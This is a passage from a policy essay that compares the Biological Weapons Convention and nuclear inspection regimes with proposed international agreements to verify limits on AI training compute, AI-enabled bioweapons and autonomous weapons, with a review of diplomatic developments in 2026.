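Wasil and colleagues compared the BWC with the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the chemical weapons treaty that the OPCW implements, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary system for coordinating export controls. They concluded that any international agreement on AI would probably have to be based on verification.

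Their cases are better evidence of what inspectors can do once someone else has exposed a suspected violation. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. Security Council sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring. Defectors also exposed the Soviet biological programme, but under the BWC nobody was responsible for following up. Inspectors do less to ensure that violators are punished. OPCW members suspended Syria's rights after it continued to use chemical weapons, but Russia's vetoes in the Security Council helped Syria avoid stronger penalties.

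Agreements on AI probably need verification more than agreements on biology did. The United States could accept a BWC without verification because Soviet cheating seemed to do it little harm. A government that stopped training advanced AI while a rival secretly continued might fall behind in a technology it valued highly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect governments to refuse limits on their own AI if they cannot trust others to observe the same limits.

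### Technologies that nobody built

Human cloning is weak evidence that bans can hold back something people want. Some advocates of a halt to advanced AI point out that nobody has cloned a person, although the technology looked close in the late 1990s. But cloning's failure rate would have kept most doctors away even without bans. Critics are also right that nobody with money or an army wanted clones, and they add that companies and governments badly want advanced AI.

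In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a longer list of technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they forget the weapons that governments didn't build. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

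The warning is fair, but many of the governments on Maas's list had a substitute for what they gave up. The United States didn't need nuclear-powered bombers once it had long-range missiles. Maas may also give treaties some credit they don't deserve. He writes that treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but American cloud seeding over Vietnam stopped in 1972, and governments signed the treaty against such methods in 1977. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons also came before the BWC.

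Maas is cautious about AI. He thinks governments found it easier to hold back from a technology when its development was long and uncertain, with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. But AI developers can sell each version while they work on the next.

Civil nuclear power is a harder test of restraint than cloning, because large companies wanted it and it made money. After 1978, American companies did not start building any new reactors for about 35 years, largely because regulation and construction costs had made them a bad investment. But they could burn coal and gas instead, and other countries kept building reactors. One country could plausibly slow its own AI industry in this way, but it could not stop a rival. Fear of a rival is one of the main reasons governments give for not slowing down.

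Medical research is a more useful precedent. Funders, journals and drug regulators could insist on consent because researchers needed funding, publication and approval. AI developers similarly need advanced chips, electricity and large markets, and governments could make access to any of these conditional on following safety rules. As in medicine, this would work better on a company than on a government that wanted the work for its own military.

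### How close the analogies are

The table compares biological weapons, human cloning and human experimentation with the training of advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of what developers can build.

| | Biological weapons | Human cloning | Experiments without consent | Training advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incentive to break the rule** | Low for most states, because the weapons are unpredictable and nuclear powers have alternatives | Low, because most attempts fail and few people want a clone | Moderate, because researchers can usually get similar data lawfully | Very high, because companies expect revenue and states expect military and economic advantage |
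| **Telling permitted from forbidden work** | Hard, because the same culture can serve a vaccine or a weapon | Easy once a doctor transfers a cloned embryo to a woman | Fairly easy for anyone who can talk to the subjects | Easy if the rule limits computing, hard if it limits purpose |
| **Physical footprint** | Small, because an ordinary building is enough | Small, because a fertility clinic is enough | Small, because a hospital ward or prison is enough | Large during the biggest training runs, tiny for a finished model |
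| **Actors** | A small number of states, and possibly some terrorist groups | Private clinics and a few laboratories | Governments, companies and individual doctors | A few companies and states at the front, with many more behind them |
| **Time between breach and harm** | Usually years of development, then days once somebody uses the weapon | Months, with harm to the mother and child | Often none, because the experiment is the harm | Months of training, then possibly days |
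| **Insiders who might speak** | Thousands in a large programme, few in a small one | A small team and the family | Staff and surviving victims | Hundreds or thousands of employees, but fewer if AI systems do more of the research |

AI is the worst case in the first row, which is probably the most important row. Downs and colleagues argue that a treaty requiring a large sacrifice needs a strong penalty behind it, and a limit on AI would require much more of leading states than the BWC required of Kiribati or even of the United States under Nixon. The second and third rows give more reason for hope, but only if the agreement limits something inspectors can measure.

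Having many insiders does not ensure that one will expose a violation early. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people, but no senior insider exposed it for about seventeen years. AI employees in open societies can speak to journalists much more easily than Soviet scientists could, but those in a secret state project might be just as isolated as the Soviet scientists were.

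### Why chips are easier to count than germs

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which they call compute and measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips for months.

Inspectors learn little by counting germs, because germs multiply, so UN inspectors in Iraq counted imports of growth medium instead. They could learn more by counting AI chips, which do not multiply. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could check those companies' sales records, which the suspected government did not write. A large cluster is also hard to hide because it uses so much power. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and supporting equipment, 32,000 of them would need roughly 45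 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 average American homes.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that with enough preparation, governments could make checking chips no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. For example, states may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. He roughly estimates that chip inspections would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

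Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, although they have faced only a few known attempts to cheat. But an earlier version of the IAEA's system concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system only after Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. The United States raised a similar problem when it objected to the BWC protocol in 2001, arguing that a cheat would simply work somewhere else. This objection is weaker for AI, because a hidden cluster still needs thousands of chips from a short list of suppliers.

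Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for this and for the search for hidden sites. Half of them use hardware:

- Security features inside the chips could record traces of the work they do.
- Devices on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with the work the developer declared.
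- Sensors could measure how much power a data centre uses, while inspectors rerun samples of the declared training on computers that both sides trust. If the results match and the declared work explains all the power, there is little room for a secret training run.

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could begin these fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work if staff were loyal or frightened. The hardware layers could be much more precise, but some of the devices don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around these layers until engineers do much more research. They recommend pilot programmes in which testers try to defeat the proposed systems. Such tests could show how often cheating is detected, which nobody measured during the BWC's trial visits in the 1990s.

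### Copies, cheaper training and scattered chips

The comparison with nuclear material gets much weaker once training ends. An inspector may notice a theft of uranium because the owner is left with less of it, but copying a model leaves the original intact, and the copy fits on a few storage drives. Once a company publishes a model for download, no government can reliably recall it. A finished model is therefore much more like a germ than a stock of uranium, since a few people can hide it and make as many copies as they want.

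Training a model to the same level of ability also tends to take less compute over time. Suppose each chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips three months. If better methods halved the compute needed for the same ability every year, about 4,000 chips would be enough after three years and 1,000 after five, even if the chips never improved. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, so after five years, training that was once well within their range would be close to falling outside it.

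A government or company could also spread the chips across many buildings. With 32,000 chips in 64 buildings, each would hold 500 and draw about 0.7 megawatts, too little to stand out in most cities. Training would usually be slower because the sites would have to exchange data over longer and slower connections, but better methods could reduce the slowdown. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres and scattered chips as a separate task from checking the known ones.

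Sales records would help inspectors track scattered chips more than satellite images would, but only chips sold after the records began. For older chips, inspectors would have the same problem as UNSCOM, which could not establish how much Iraq's government had started with. This is a good reason to start keeping records before any treaty exists. Baker recommends an incomplete early system that governments could quickly expand, and notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

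### A cap on training compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a full treaty text, which Miotti wrote while at the AI company Conjecture. The treaty's parties would prohibit civilian and military AI systems that took more than 10^24 operations to develop. Developers of systems that took more than 10^21 operations would have to show that they were following safety regulations.

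A numerical cap avoids the BWC's most persistent problem, which is that governments can argue for years about whether a laboratory has a peaceful purpose. They can in principle agree on how many operations a training run used. The agreement would still need to define an operation carefully. Miotti defines it as a 32-bit calculation, but developers now do most of their training with lower-precision calculations, so a government could claim that most of its work did not count.

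The number also has to be one that inspectors can check. About 320 of the chips in the earlier example could reach 10^24 operations in three months, and a single chip could reach 10^21 in one month. Many universities and ordinary companies have that much hardware. The draft also bans possession and use of systems above the cap, which would have covered GPT-4. OpenAI released that model in March 2023, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that it took about 20 times as much compute as the cap allows. A government could promise to delete such a model, but it would have no good way to prove that it had kept no copies, much as Iraq struggled to prove that it had destroyed its biological weapons.

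A cap of 10^26 would be easier to check, but it would allow more powerful systems, and some recent models have probably passed it already. Governments could still choose that figure and apply it only to new training runs.

**Declarations.** Miotti's draft treaty would require each party to report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips. This would be a treaty duty, whereas a false CBM report does not itself break the BWC. The draft would be stronger if chip suppliers also had to report their sales. Inspectors could then check the parties' reports against the suppliers' records, as they did with Iraq's growth medium.

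**Inspections.** The parties would accept the need to verify declared sites and detect secret ones. But the draft leaves both the rules for investigations and the creation of an inspection agency to later negotiations "in good faith". This would repeat the BWC's worst mistake, which its parties have still not managed to correct. Once governments have signed a ban, those that dislike inspections lose little by delaying them.

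The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because its inspection rules were part of the original agreement. Wasil and colleagues write that a challenge inspection under that treaty goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A suspected state would need broad support on the Council to block one. The 2001 BWC draft would have required a majority to approve an investigation of a facility, making it much easier for a suspected state to prevent one.

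Inspectors would also have to find violations quickly. If they visited each site once a year on a random day, they would have only about a one in four chance of arriving during a 90-day training run. They would need continuous sensors, or logs that the operator could not alter, to catch the other runs. Exposing the Soviet programme late was still useful, because it remained a health hazard and a treaty violation for as long as it ran. But a forbidden model may be exposed only after its owner has finished and copied it.

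**Punishment.** Under the draft, governments would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, would have little to fear from this because each has a veto there. Governments could instead agree in advance to stop selling chips to any state that refused an inspection. That could hurt a country that imports its chips, but it would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and it would hurt China less as its own production improves. The main penalty for either country would be that the other resumed training. That would deter cheating only if inspectors caught the cheat before it gained a lead worth more to it than the agreement.

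The cap would also need regular changes. The BWC's definition has lasted for half a century because it depends on purpose, while a compute limit would go out of date as training became cheaper. Miotti proposes a yearly conference to review the limits, and would later let the new agency adjust them. But neither the article on thresholds nor the one on review conferences includes a voting rule. If the parties needed consensus, one state could block changes to a cap that no longer restrained anybody. Even an up-to-date cap might miss some dangerous systems, because compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm perfect compliance with a technical rule that did little to reduce the risk.

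### Limits on AI for biological weapons

A narrower agreement could cover the use of AI to make biological weapons. On 6 August 2026, Science published a study from Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The viruses infect only bacteria and might lead to new treatments, but the study increased calls for an international agreement.

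James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis called such proposals "premature" later that month. He thinks an agreement would require the main powers to share a sense of danger and want to act on it, and he saw little sign of either in China or Russia. He says an agreement might take the form of a promise by leaders not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, or of performance thresholds like those the Missile Technology Control Regime sets for a missile's range and payload. He considers the promise unlikely and thinks too little is known about AI to set the thresholds. He would amend existing treaties instead.

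Lewis is probably right that a new promise would achieve little. The BWC already bans biological weapons however they are made, so a state that used AI to make one would break the treaty without any amendment. He is less convincing when he says that the weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan attacked Chinese towns with them in the Second World War, and the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The Soviet programme employed thousands of people, but historians can identify only two finished weapons from it, which does not suggest that such weapons are easy to make.

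In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) also starts from the existing treaty, but wants the strengthening measures to cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel. This scope fits the danger, because someone who wants to attack crops may use the same tools as someone who wants to attack people, but it would add more subjects to a BWC package that is already hard to negotiate. States might find it easier to agree on a standing group of scientific advisers. UNIDIR (2026) and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit held two meetings in August about how to design one.

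*The INTENT Framework* (2025), a policy paper from NTI, defends the BWC's purpose-based definition as durable but calls the difficulty of proving malicious intent its critical weakness. It proposes that governments also consider technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Negligence is especially relevant to AI because a company could release a model able to help with weapons work without any hostile purpose. A ban that depends on purpose would then not cover the company, although Article IV obliges its government to prevent others from making the weapons.

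Most practical proposals target individuals and small groups. RAND (2026) recommends nine overlapping measures, including restricting access to the riskiest AI tools, screening biological orders and customers, monitoring AI models for misuse, and responding faster to outbreaks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats general-purpose AI, specialised biological AI, biological data and DNA orders as separate parts of prevention.

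DNA orders resemble chip sales because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody obtains physical material, and suppliers can record who asked for it. But the software that screens orders must be kept up to date. In October 2025, researchers reported that AI-redesigned proteins could get past some screening software in computer tests, and screening companies had released fixes by the time the paper appeared. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the United States has since imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA.

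It is unclear how much AI now helps beginners. In a 2025 laboratory trial, AI models often gave novices incorrect advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND described by the same outlet. Later models may well do better.

None of this would do much to restrain a government. RAND describes a state programme as a harder target, more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of exposure. A government can make its own DNA and train or copy its own models, so screening commercial orders would hardly affect it. RAND also finds that several of the nine measures lose their effect if the United States adopts them alone. An agreement on common screening rules could therefore be useful. It could be so even without inspectors, because most governments have no interest in helping a terrorist and would give up little by joining.

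### Where governments stood in late 2026

Diplomats have more experience negotiating limits on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, than on any other use of AI. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of talks, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. The month before, 163 states had backed a call in a UN committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

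The convention works by consensus, so a few military powers could block negotiations despite wide support for them. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia, but also the United States. None of the seven states that proposed the negotiations (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) was a leading developer of AI weapons. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who also chairs the BWC Working Group, said that diplomats are "very slow".

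A compute cap would at first need support from only the few states that have most of the advanced chips or can make them, not from 163 states. Lewis is right that every additional participant makes agreement harder. The BWC instead sought wide membership and now includes nearly every state, but that did not help it get inspectors.

The main powers took smaller steps in September. President Trump and six AI and technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The United States and China also agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. This is more engagement than Lewis expected in August. The channel resembles the hotline in Miotti's draft and could help in an emergency, but neither government has agreed to declare its chips or admit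 the other's inspectors.

AI companies say they want to go a little further. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that month by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Companies under commercial pressure have reason to want their rivals to slow down too, so these calls are weak evidence that any of them would slow down alone.

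The evaluators could still help test verification. They could find out which records reveal a large training run, how much access they need, and whether companies can grant that access while protecting their secrets. The trial visits of the 1990s showed whether vaccine plants could do this. If the companies also let testers introduce discrepancies for the evaluators to find, governments would learn how often such checks work before having to rely on them.
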